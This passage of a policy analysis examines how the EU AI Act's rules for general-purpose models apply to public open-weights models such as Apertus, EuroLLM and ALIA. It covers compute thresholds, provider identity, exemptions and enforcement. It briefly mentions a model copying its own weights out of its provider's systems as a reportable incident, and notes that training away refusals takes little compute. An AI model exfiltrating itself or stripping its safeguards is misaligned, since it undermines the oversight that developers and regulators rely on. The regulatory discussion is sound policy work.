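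A third of the compute used to train Apertus 1.0 is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center used to train ALIA-40B from scratch. For Prelude, a third would mean training on more than 3 trillion further tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning takes around 1% of pretraining compute, as with EuroLLM-22B, so probably almost none of the people who have adapted Apertus count as providers. The European Commission accepts that few modifications meet the one-third criterion now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

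The Commission's rule is meant to make modifiers responsible when they significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor measure of such changes, because someone who trains away a model's refusals may greatly change its risk with very little compute. The criterion is again only indicative, so the Commission could in principle still treat that person as a provider, but the guidelines give little idea of when it would.

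### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the threshold or after it learns that the model will, whichever is earlier. Providers usually learn this in advance because they reserve computing time before a large run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute beforehand and to notify it before training begins if the estimate is above 10^25. They must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they got it. Providers with lower estimates should track their compute throughout the model's life.

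A provider that contests the classification in its notification bears the burden of proof, and its most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. It can support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view such a model still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep managing.

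A provider that argues its model poses no systemic risk must keep meeting its duties unless the Commission accepts the argument, and it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A public model that barely crossed the threshold would have a good case. Apertus 1.0 did no better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The other route into the stricter tier is designation by the Commission under Article 52(4) of the Act. The Commission must conclude, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available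 to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

This last criterion is easier to apply to commercial services than to public models. A company that sells access has a customer list, but the developer of an open-weights model cannot easily tell how many businesses are running copies of it. A public model could therefore become widely used without its developer being able to supply the count specified in the Act, although the Commission can weigh other evidence of reach.

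A designated provider takes on the stricter duties when it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest and must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to report that the model had crossed the threshold. In that case the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

### How well compute predicts capability

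The threshold is useful only if models with more training compute are generally more capable. The table below combines compute estimates with the scores that *EuroLLM-22B* reports for difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and mathematics (MATH-500). The compute estimates for the Qwen and Llama models assume the token counts that *ÜberWeb* lists for smaller models from the same families.

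| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 2.2 × 10^23 | 42.3 | 36.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.4 × 10^23 | 50.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 6.5 × 10^23 | 76.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| Apertus 70B (1.0) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 74.1 | 85.7 |

The last three models used almost the same amount of training compute, but their MMLU-Pro scores range from 42 to 74. The best model in the table used about a tenth of Apertus's compute, and EuroLLM-9B matches Apertus on MMLU-Pro with a thirtieth. More compute helps within the EuroLLM family, but compute is a bad guide to performance when comparing models from different developers.

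Fine-tuning is part of the reason. The EuroLLM team acknowledges that its 22B base model is still behind the Apertus base model, so the additional pretraining did help Apertus. After fine-tuning, EuroLLM did better on most of the English tests. Fine-tuning takes few FLOP, and its effect depends heavily on the quality of the examples. These comparisons all involve models below the threshold, so they do not show how well 10^25 FLOP separates the most dangerous models from the rest. They do suggest that a total somewhat above or below the threshold is, by itself, weak evidence of how capable a model is.

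Distillation makes the problem worse because a small model can learn from a much larger model's answers, and the larger model's training compute does not count toward the small model's total. The EuroLLM team fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B on other models' answers in a similar way, and the improved examples raised its MMLU-Pro score from 31.4 to 42.3.

Training a model to reason at length before answering also raises its capability. That training counts towards the threshold, but the extra compute the model uses each time it answers does not, because the Act counts only compute used before deployment. The EuroLLM team removed all the worked reasoning from its fine-tuning examples. Anyone who wanted a stronger model could put it back and would probably stay far below both the threshold and the limit in the one-third rule.

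Training methods also improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed the model design and training algorithm, which improved efficiency by 30–40% in tests on small models. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore corresponds to a gradually higher level of capability.

A model can also cross the threshold without being especially capable. A large share of Apertus's training compute went to languages other than English. A token of Romansh takes as much compute as a token of English, but it probably does much less to help a model write software or plan a cyberattack. Training on a great deal of multilingual text can therefore bring a public model close to the threshold, and the first public model to cross it may well be less capable than many commercial models below it.

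Compute is still a useful measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before there is a model to test. A FLOP count is also easy to produce and does not depend on how hard the testers tried. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable basis at present for its lower threshold. If a weak model exceeds the stricter tier's threshold, its provider has the right to rebut the classification. Missing a dangerous model is more worrying, because a provider whose model falls below that threshold has no duty to notify anyone.

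### Proposals to change the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks or other indicators. It has been under pressure to change the threshold since before the duties first applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

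Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models and would remove the public developers' main reason to worry about the stricter tier. At 10^26 FLOP, for example, a model the size of Apertus 70B would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to qualify. But a higher threshold would also exclude more of the efficient models that are more capable than their compute suggests. Adding capability benchmarks would address that problem more directly, provided that someone runs them on models whose providers have no duty to do so.

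## Universities and consortia as legal providers, and the duties they carry

The AI Act makes a model's provider responsible for publishing a summary of the training data, answering the AI Office's questions and paying any fines. It is not obvious who the provider is for Prelude 9B, which twenty universities, companies and computing centres built together, or for ALIA, a Spanish government programme for which a supercomputing centre trains the models.

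### Who counts as the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" can be a provider if it releases under its own name a model that it developed or commissioned. Universities and ministries clearly qualify. "Other body" may even cover a consortium that is not a legal entity.

The European Commission's guidelines explain who counts as the provider in some typical cases. If one body has another develop a model and then releases it, the body that ordered the model is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to a repository run by someone else remains the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. This needs a case-by-case assessment of the facts and the contracts between the partners, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines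 for GPAI Models* (2025).

If the coordinator is the provider, the other partners have no provider duties for the model. For example, a university that cleaned the Finnish data contributed to the model but did not place it on the market. The coordinator is then responsible for work it did not do and may find hard to check.

Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, so it is the most likely provider of Prelude. But the consortium released Prelude in its own name and did not identify a provider under the AI Act in its announcement. It did state there that it alone is responsible for the page's contents, but this is weak evidence that it is the provider, because the statement is a standard disclaimer that protects the EU as funder. An EU grant consortium is normally a contract between its members and has no assets of its own, which is a practical reason to hold the coordinator responsible.

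EuroLLM's legal provider is harder to identify because the project is a looser collaboration. Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon is the best candidate because its group leads the research, but leading the research does not necessarily mean placing the model on the market. In a dispute, the Commission would probably look at who controls the repository and what the partners agreed about releases.

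The provider of ALIA could be either the digital transformation ministry or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). It is probably BSC, which trained the model and publishes the weights from its own account. The ministry is a candidate because ALIA is the name of a government programme and the prime minister announced the model. If BSC uploads the weights on the ministry's behalf, the ministry could be the provider under the Commission's rule for commissioned models, but it would still depend on BSC for almost all the information it had to report.

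The table shows the likely provider of each model and when the basic duties start to apply.

| Model | Likely provider | Release | Provider must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B | Charles University | December 2026 | from release |
| EuroLLM-22B | Instituto Superior Técnico | December 2025 | from release |
| EuroLLM-9B | Instituto Superior Técnico | December 2024 | by 2 August 2027 |
| ALIA-40B | BSC | January 2025 | by 2 August 2027 |

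The August 2027 deadline for ALIA-40B seems to cover its newer versions too, because they count as the same model and the Commission applies the deadline to an older model's entire lifecycle. BSC released the instruction-tuned version in December 2025, four months after the duties began for new models, but on this reading BSC still has until August 2027 to comply.

### When a free upload counts as a market release

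A model reaches the market when someone first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission gives the example of uploading a model to a public repository for direct download.

An organisation that uses its own model only internally can still have these duties if the use is essential for providing a service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A tax agency that used its own unpublished model to decide whom to audit, for instance, would probably be covered.

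A university that gives away a model may still be acting commercially. The Commission says its examples should be read together with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a non-profit organisation can act commercially, and the relevant factors include how regularly it supplies products and what it intends. A doctoral student who uploads one experimental model can reasonably argue that this is not a commercial activity. The large public projects have a much weaker argument, because they release whole families of models under a licence that allows commercial use, and ALIA's sponsor promotes it to companies.

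### The research exclusion

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) permanently excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model, but only until the model reaches the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, this exclusion covers work aimed at a product.

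A consortium can spend years preparing data and training a model before most of the duties begin. The main exception is the duty to notify the Commission before a training run that will cross the systemic-risk threshold.

The word "sole" makes the permanent exclusion narrow. It could cover, for example, the small models that OpenEuroLLM trained to find the right mix of languages. Prelude is a less clear case because OpenEuroLLM describes it as a research foundation for further fine-tuning but also releases it under Apache 2.0, which lets companies use it in products immediately. ALIA hardly qualifies, since the government planned from the start to use it in the tax agency and in medicine.

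The Commission had pure research models in mind when it raised its rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP, but it did not create a general exemption for universities.

Stakeholders have asked the European Commission to clarify how the research exemptions work in practice, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. Such guidance might not settle the question for language models. For now, a university that wants to rely on the exclusion would be safer limiting access to researchers, but this would defeat much of the purpose of a public model.

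### The basic duties and the open-source exemption

Article 53 sets out the four basic duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation for the authorities must cover the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider gives it to the AI Office on request, and national authorities can obtain it through the AI Office if they need it for their own supervision.

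Companies that build on the model need different information, such as what it can do, what inputs it accepts and how to integrate it. The provider must offer this without being asked, and must keep both sets of documents up to date for as long as the model is in use.

The open-source exemption lifts only these two documentation duties. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy that includes a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and it must summarise its training data using the Commission's template. These duties remain because a free licence reveals little about where the training text came from or whether the developer respected copyright.

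To qualify for the exemption, a provider must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires large users to buy a separate licence. The licence may require credit to the original developer and may place proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk. Apache 2.0 meets the licence conditions.

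The model must also be free of charge in a fairly strict sense. According to the European Commission, providers may sell optional support but may not make users buy it to get access. Requiring personal data for access also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. A university that requires registration before download should therefore be careful how it uses the registration data.

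The usage information that the provider publishes with the weights must describe the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means for integrating it into a system. An exempt provider therefore still publishes part of what the downstream documentation would contain, though not a record of its tests.

### What the projects have published

OpenEuroLLM publishes Prelude's model card with the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. It has also released most of the training data, although in early December 2026 it was still preparing the data from the final training phase. Anyone can check much of the summary against the text itself, which is rarely possible for a commercial model.

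Open data does not settle the copyright question, however. Prelude's training text comes from existing collections such as DCLM, Nemotron-CC and HPLT 3.0. A provider that uses such collections depends partly on how their creators handled opt-outs, but it still needs its own copyright policy. Publishing the data also makes any mistakes easier for rights holders to find.

The EuroLLM team's published data and technical report contain much of the information needed for the training-data summary, but the provider still has to put it in the Commission's template. EuroLLM-22B came out after August 2025, so its provider does not get the extra two years to comply that providers of earlier models have.

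BSC describes ALIA's data sources and proportions in the model card and has until August 2027 to complete the formal documents. It will not have to retrain the model to correct past actions if doing so would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The European Commission accepts that some information about older training data may no longer be available, but providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training-data summary.

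### The duties for systemic-risk models

If a public model entered the stricter tier, its provider would have to provide the full documentation and meet the Article 55 duties on evaluation, risk management, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice divides these duties into ten commitments.

A signatory starts with a safety and security framework that covers all its systemic-risk models. The framework explains how the signatory will identify and analyse systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model becomes more dangerous. The signatory must define levels of risk in advance, so that it cannot decide after testing that whatever it found is acceptable.

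Before releasing a model, the provider sends the AI Office a model report, which applies the framework to that model. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards, and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must update the report when something important changes, for example when new tools make the model much more capable.

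After release, the provider has to watch for serious incidents. Under the Code, the deadline for a first report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The Commission also counts a model copying its own weights out of the provider's systems as a cybersecurity breach.

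Incident reporting is difficult for an open model because its developer cannot see what people do with their copies. The developer would have to rely on users, researchers and the press to learn of incidents. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least search its logs.

The security commitment, by contrast, is lighter for models whose weights are published. A signatory must protect the weights against theft only until it publishes them, and a model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for download. Developers of a model more capable than existing open ones would still need good security before release, which could be difficult on a supercomputer that many research groups share.

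The Code also specifies who should do this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, the owners manage the risks from day to day, and those responsible for assurance check independently that the process works. The provider has to give the people in all four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

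### Who has signed the Code

No organisation appears to have signed the Code on behalf of OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM, ALIA or Apertus. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The list includes no universities or supercomputing centres, so Charles University, Instituto Superior Técnico and BSC are all absent.

Some signatories have ties to the public projects. Aleph Alpha is a partner in OpenEuroLLM, but its signature covers its own models and does not bind the consortium. LINAGORA, a French software company that has also signed, led the development of Lucie, a language model trained on France's public Jean Zay supercomputer, so it is probably the clearest example of a signatory that develops public models.

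The four projects lose little at present by not signing the code of practice. Its safety chapter is for systemic-risk models, and the open-source exemption removes most of what its transparency chapter covers, so only the copyright chapter would be of much practical use. The European Commission allows providers below the systemic-risk tier to adopt the safety commitments voluntarily, so a public developer could practise before it had to comply.

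The position would change if a model crossed the threshold. A provider that has not signed the Code has to show by other means that it meets the duties, for instance by analysing how its measures differ from the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its model. A university with few legal staff would probably find signing easier.

### How well the duties suit universities and consortia

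The Act's rules on fines fit companies better than public bodies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% figure is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Many universities have less income than that, so their maximum is €15 million. It is also debatable how much of a public grant counts as turnover. If a large company such as AMD, whose subsidiary co-leads OpenEuroLLM, were the provider of a model, the maximum would be far higher.

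The maximum fine of €15 million is large for a research project, at about one and a half times the initial investment in ALIA. The Commission would have to keep any fine proportionate, and it can reduce the amount for a provider that has implemented the Code's commitments, so a university that made an honest mistake is unlikely to be fined close to the maximum. But a fine could still come out of money meant for research or teaching, and in ALIA's case one public body would be paying another.

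Public bodies that provide models have no special protection from fines under the Act. Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, lacks the clause in Article 99 that lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can face fines for most other breaches. The 2026 amendments extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no equivalent for universities.

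Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the grounds for fining a provider include ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer and failing to give the Commission access to the model, as well as releasing a badly documented model. The breach must be intentional or negligent. A consortium of 20 partners could easily look negligent if nobody had agreed who should reply to requests.

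Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the AI Office now expects providers to have prepared.

The duration of a provider's duties is a bigger problem for a consortium than fines. A grant pays for staff and computing for a fixed period, but people may use the model for much longer. The Commission expects providers to keep documentation current throughout a model's lifecycle and, for systemic-risk models, to assess risks continuously. If the consortium is the provider and then dissolves, it is unclear who inherits these duties. If the coordinator is the provider, a legal entity remains, but the engineers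 who understand the model may have left and the computing time will have run out.

The partners could solve the legal half of this problem cheaply by naming the provider in their consortium agreement and on the model card. Solving the practical half would require funding at least a small team after the grant ends to update documents, answer authorities and deal with incident reports.

Few universities employ people to manage systemic risk, but many have relevant experience from running biosafety committees and research ethics boards, and the supercomputing centres have security teams. Research groups usually lack the separation of roles that the Code requires. The professor who leads the training may also be the person who knows most about its risks and most wants to publish. Someone else at the university would need enough expertise and authority to delay a release.

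Supporters of public models can reply that openness already meets much of what these duties require. OpenEuroLLM publishes its training code, logs, data and evaluation scores, and could assemble most of the technical documentation from them fairly quickly. A closed company has to write documents for a regulator because outsiders cannot see how it built its model. I think this reply is largely right for the documentation duties in Article 53, but a regulator still needs a readable account and cannot be expected to piece one together from ten trillion tokens and a training log.

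Openness helps much less with the duties in Article 55. A complete training log does not show whether the model can help someone attack a hospital's network, and a provider that publishes benchmark scores must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Releasing the weights lets other people run the missing tests, but the provider then cannot withdraw the model if those tests go badly.

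## Apertus: a public model from outside the EU

Switzerland is not in the EU, but the AI Act applies to Apertus because anyone in the EU can download it. The Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and uploading the weights to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. The Apertus team accepts that the Act applies and has filled in the Commission's template for describing training data. The completed template, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), gives 14 July 2026 as the date Apertus 1.5 entered the EU market, ten days before the public launch.

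The summary lists the Swiss National AI Institute as the provider. ETH Zurich and EPFL founded the institute in 2024, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). If the institute is not a legal entity, the provider is probably one or both of these universities, which are federal institutions with their own legal personality. Both versions of Apertus came out after 2 August 2025, so the basic duties have applied to them since release.

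A non-EU developer can't avoid the Act just by releasing a model at home. Suppose a software company in Zurich builds a Swiss model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot to an Austrian city. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), the model is then on the EU market and its original developer is the provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including for products built on the model, the software company becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties.

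### When Apertus needs a representative in the EU

Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, the representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, gives the AI Office information and cooperates with the authorities. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and tell the AI Office.

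The open-source exemption removes the duty to appoint a representative, along with the two documentation duties. The Apertus team appears to rely on it, because its training-data summary has only the template's instructions in the field for a representative.

The team's claim to the exemption is good but not certain. According to Swiss AI's model card, anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 must share an email address and username with the developers. This could count as payment if the team used the addresses for anything beyond security, and the team would then lose the exemption and already need a representative. The team could also lose the exemption if any restriction in the acceptable use policy goes further than safety requires.

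| | Below the systemic-risk tier, with the exemption | In the systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | required | required |
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | not required | required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | not required | required |
| Authorised representative in the EU | not required | required |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports, security | not required | required |

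Apertus 1.5 used roughly three-quarters of the compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A later version that crossed this threshold would need an EU representative before release, even if the Commission was still considering an argument that the model posed no such risk.

### Opt-outs applied to old data

The team's most unusual compliance measure concerns websites that do not want AI developers to use their text. A site can list the crawlers it blocks in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so text collected in 2015 stays in their datasets even if the site opts out in 2024.

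Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the opt-outs retroactively. They took the million English and the million non-English web domains that contributed the most text and fetched the January 2025 version of each site's robots.txt file. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the site's content from all their web data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

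The opt-out filtering misses some text. The team kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file it could not find, and it did not check smaller sites outside the two lists. A newspaper that blocks crawlers from its own site cannot block them from a blog that has copied its articles. Apertus 1.5 also reuses the January 2025 list, although its training data runs to April 2026. The data may therefore still include older pages from a site that first opted out in mid-2025.

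The team also restricted itself to datasets with permissive licences and excluded those with "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to release the result on the same terms. But the summary lists People's Speech, a speech collection, as partly share-alike and does not specify which part the team used. Outsiders can spot this kind of problem only because the team published the list.

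### Personal data and toxic text

The filter for personal data searches only for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in the international IBAN format, and replaces each with a marker. Names, home addresses and medical histories stay in because they do not follow fixed patterns that are easy to find. The team did not apply the filter to mathematics and program code, where it produced too many false alarms.

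To remove toxic text, the team trained classifiers for nine languages and dropped the 5% of documents in each that scored highest. Apertus 1.0 was trained on more than 1,800 languages, so nearly all of them had no such filter, though the nine include several of the largest. In the summary, this filtering is the main answer to the template's question about illegal content. But the classifiers mostly learned to recognise prejudice, violence and abuse, so a calm technical explanation of how to culture a pathogen would probably pass.

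### Measures against memorisation

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word, which can infringe copyright. The Apertus team tried to prevent this with a technique called Goldfish loss. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to predict every token, but Goldfish loss skips about one in 50:

loss = average of −log p over the tokens that are not skipped

The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them. The text just before a token determines whether it is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped in every copy of a passage that appears on a hundred websites. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict those tokens without having been trained to do so there.

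A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model predicts each one correctly 70% of the time, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.7^10, or about 3%. For formulaic text, where it might predict each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%. The institute's claim that the technique "disables" verbatim memorisation beyond 50 tokens is therefore too strong as a general rule.

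The experimental evidence for Goldfish loss is good, however. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, including some once and others up to 128 times, and tested whether the model could recite them. They report that Goldfish loss suppressed verbatim recall even after 128 repetitions. It does not stop a model from paraphrasing a book, and it gives little protection to personal data, because a name and phone number are usually short enough to fit between two skipped tokens.

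### Documentation and the Code of Practice

The Apertus team has published its code, its data-preparation scripts, intermediate checkpoints of Apertus 1.0 and a long technical report, far more than the Act requires of an exempt provider. The formal summary is weaker. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave it a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness in *Apertus v1.5* (2026). The low grades come largely from one section, where the institute ticked a box stating that it had used web crawlers but gave no details. The sections on public datasets and data processing got full marks.

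The institute ticked "No" on the template's question about whether it had signed the Code of Practice. It is easy to mistake for a signatory because Apertus 1.0 was published with a file named "Apertus_EU_Code_of_Practice". That file is the team's own account of its practices and does not bind it to the Code's commitments.

When Apertus launched, Swisscom (2025) said the model was developed with "due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law and the AI Act's transparency obligations. This fairly describes the measures above, which address copyright, privacy and disclosure. A regulator can learn little from them about whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

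### Swiss law and Swiss testing

Switzerland has no general AI law that would fill this gap. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, an international treaty on AI and human rights. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that the Federal Council reviewed progress in October 2026. General rules are to cover only areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Other changes will mostly be made sector by sector, alongside voluntary codes for industry. Public consultation on the binding rules is due in spring 2027.

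None of this amounts to a Swiss version of the AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, welcomes international governance of AI if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Linda de Ventura, a Social Democratic member of parliament, and 14 colleagues proposed that Switzerland use the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva to start work on a binding treaty on severe AI risks. The government shares some of their concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

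No Swiss state body appears to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities. In *Artificial intelligence*, the Swiss Federal Chancellery lists the federal offices that deal with AI. The Office of Justice is drafting the law, the Office of Communications handles the non-binding measures, and a competence network answers questions from within the administration. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*, the Federal Council planned to consider expanding a federal coordination office for AI in 2026, but such an office could do its job without the staff or computers to test models. Swiss IT Magazine reported in September that the administration had dropped two planned AI measures because only two million francs were available.

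Much of Switzerland's technical expertise is at ETH Zurich and EPFL. An EPFL laboratory has worked with the UN's computing centre on a framework for assessing the safety of language models. These researchers could probably evaluate Apertus well, but their universities also build it. An independent Swiss evaluation would need people from elsewhere, or at least a unit that did not answer to the same management.

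### What the AI Office could enforce

If a later version of Apertus became a systemic-risk model, the AI Office could ask for documents, evaluate the model and demand measures to reduce the risk. The Act gives the Office the same powers over Swiss providers as over French ones, but the consequences of refusing differ.

The authorised representative would give the AI Office a contact inside the EU and would hold the technical documentation, so the AI Office could get at least that without help from Switzerland. But the representative could not hand over unpublished test results that the developers had kept in Zurich, and the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, not the representative.

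The Commission could fine the provider but might struggle to collect the money. The EU treaties oblige courts in the member states to enforce such fines, but they don't bind Swiss courts, so the Commission might have to find assets in the EU or wait for the provider to pay voluntarily. Its officials would also need permission to inspect the supercomputer in Lugano, because Swiss criminal law forbids unauthorized official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory.

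In practice, the institutes would probably cooperate. They take part in EU research programmes, and ignoring European regulators would make it harder to persuade public bodies, the model's intended users, to adopt it. Refusing access would also gain them little, because the AI Office can download the model. The AI Office needs the institutes mainly for unpublished information, such as tests on unreleased versions.

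### Restricting a model that people have already downloaded

The AI Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers by switching it off. Apertus 70B, by contrast, is a set of files of about 140 gigabytes (70 billion parameters at two bytes each), which fits on an ordinary portable drive. People have downloaded Apertus models millions of times. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so the developers have no general right to make users delete their copies.

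An order could still have some effect. The institute could take down its own files and ask repositories to remove copies. Companies and public bodies that offer Apertus as an online service could stop. This would affect ordinary users, because the model card's example for running the 70B model splits it across four GPUs, and few people own that much hardware. But someone determined to misuse the model could rent the GPUs or use a compressed version.

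The contact details that complicate the open-source exemption would at least let the developers warn everyone who had downloaded the model from them. They already ask users to download new weights every six months, partly so that people's requests to delete personal data take effect. But nothing forces users to do so, and the first two versions came out more than ten months apart. Switching to the newer weights may not remove much personal data either, because the team made Apertus 1.5 by training Apertus 1.0 further. Filtering a person's details out of the new data does not reliably remove what the model learned from the old data.

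The AI Office therefore has much more influence before release than after. But the notification before training might give it little warning. The extra training that would take Apertus 1.5 over the threshold would last about three weeks on the 4,096 GPUs used for Apertus 1.0, plus any time spent on fine-tuning and preparing the release. An evaluation that takes longer than that would finish before release only if the Swiss team agreed to wait.

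## Who has the legal power to assess a public model

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models such as ALIA and Apertus. National authorities supervise most of the products that others build on them. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls this division a hybrid enforcement model. The division is hardest to apply when a problem with a product comes from the model inside it.

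### Who supervises models and who supervises systems

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activemind.legal, *Article 88*). The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its decisions are legally the Commission's. A national authority that suspects a problem in a model cannot use these powers against the developer, but it can ask the Commission to use them where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

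Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules, enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems. They can demand documents, test a system and order a non-compliant one off the national market. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for systems that EU institutions use, so it would supervise a chatbot that the Commission built on EuroLLM for its own staff.

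Article 75 makes an exception for systems whose developer also made the model. The original version, in activemind.legal's *Article 75*, gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office's competence exclusive from 2 August 2026. It also extended that competence to systems from other companies in the model developer's corporate group, and to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

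National authorities remain responsible for some AI systems even if one company made both the model and the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and banks.

The amendment matters a great deal for commercial chatbots but much less for public models, whose developers mostly publish weights and leave others to build products. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models inside it, so the AI Office now supervises both. The AI Office would also supervise a chatbot that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) offered on ALIA, but the Spanish authority would supervise one that a hospital built on the same weights.

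This makes the uncertainty about who provides ALIA more important. If the legal provider is Spain's digital transformation ministry, the AI Office has authority over a chatbot that the ministry builds on ALIA. If the provider is BSC, the Spanish authority probably does. It is also unclear whether a ministry and a public research centre could count as one "undertaking", the term Article 75 uses for a corporate group.

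The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over the systems in its remit than over models. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets its officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and requires national authorities to call in the police if necessary. The articles on models contain no general power to enter a developer's premises. However, the procedure for system cases is less settled, because the Commission's detailed rules were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared in November.

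### The Commission's powers over models

The table lists the Commission's powers over models, and the Scientific Panel's power to alert it, with what triggers each.

| Power | Trigger | Does it reach models below the systemic-risk tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | the Commission needs it to check compliance, or the Scientific Panel needs it for its tasks | yes |
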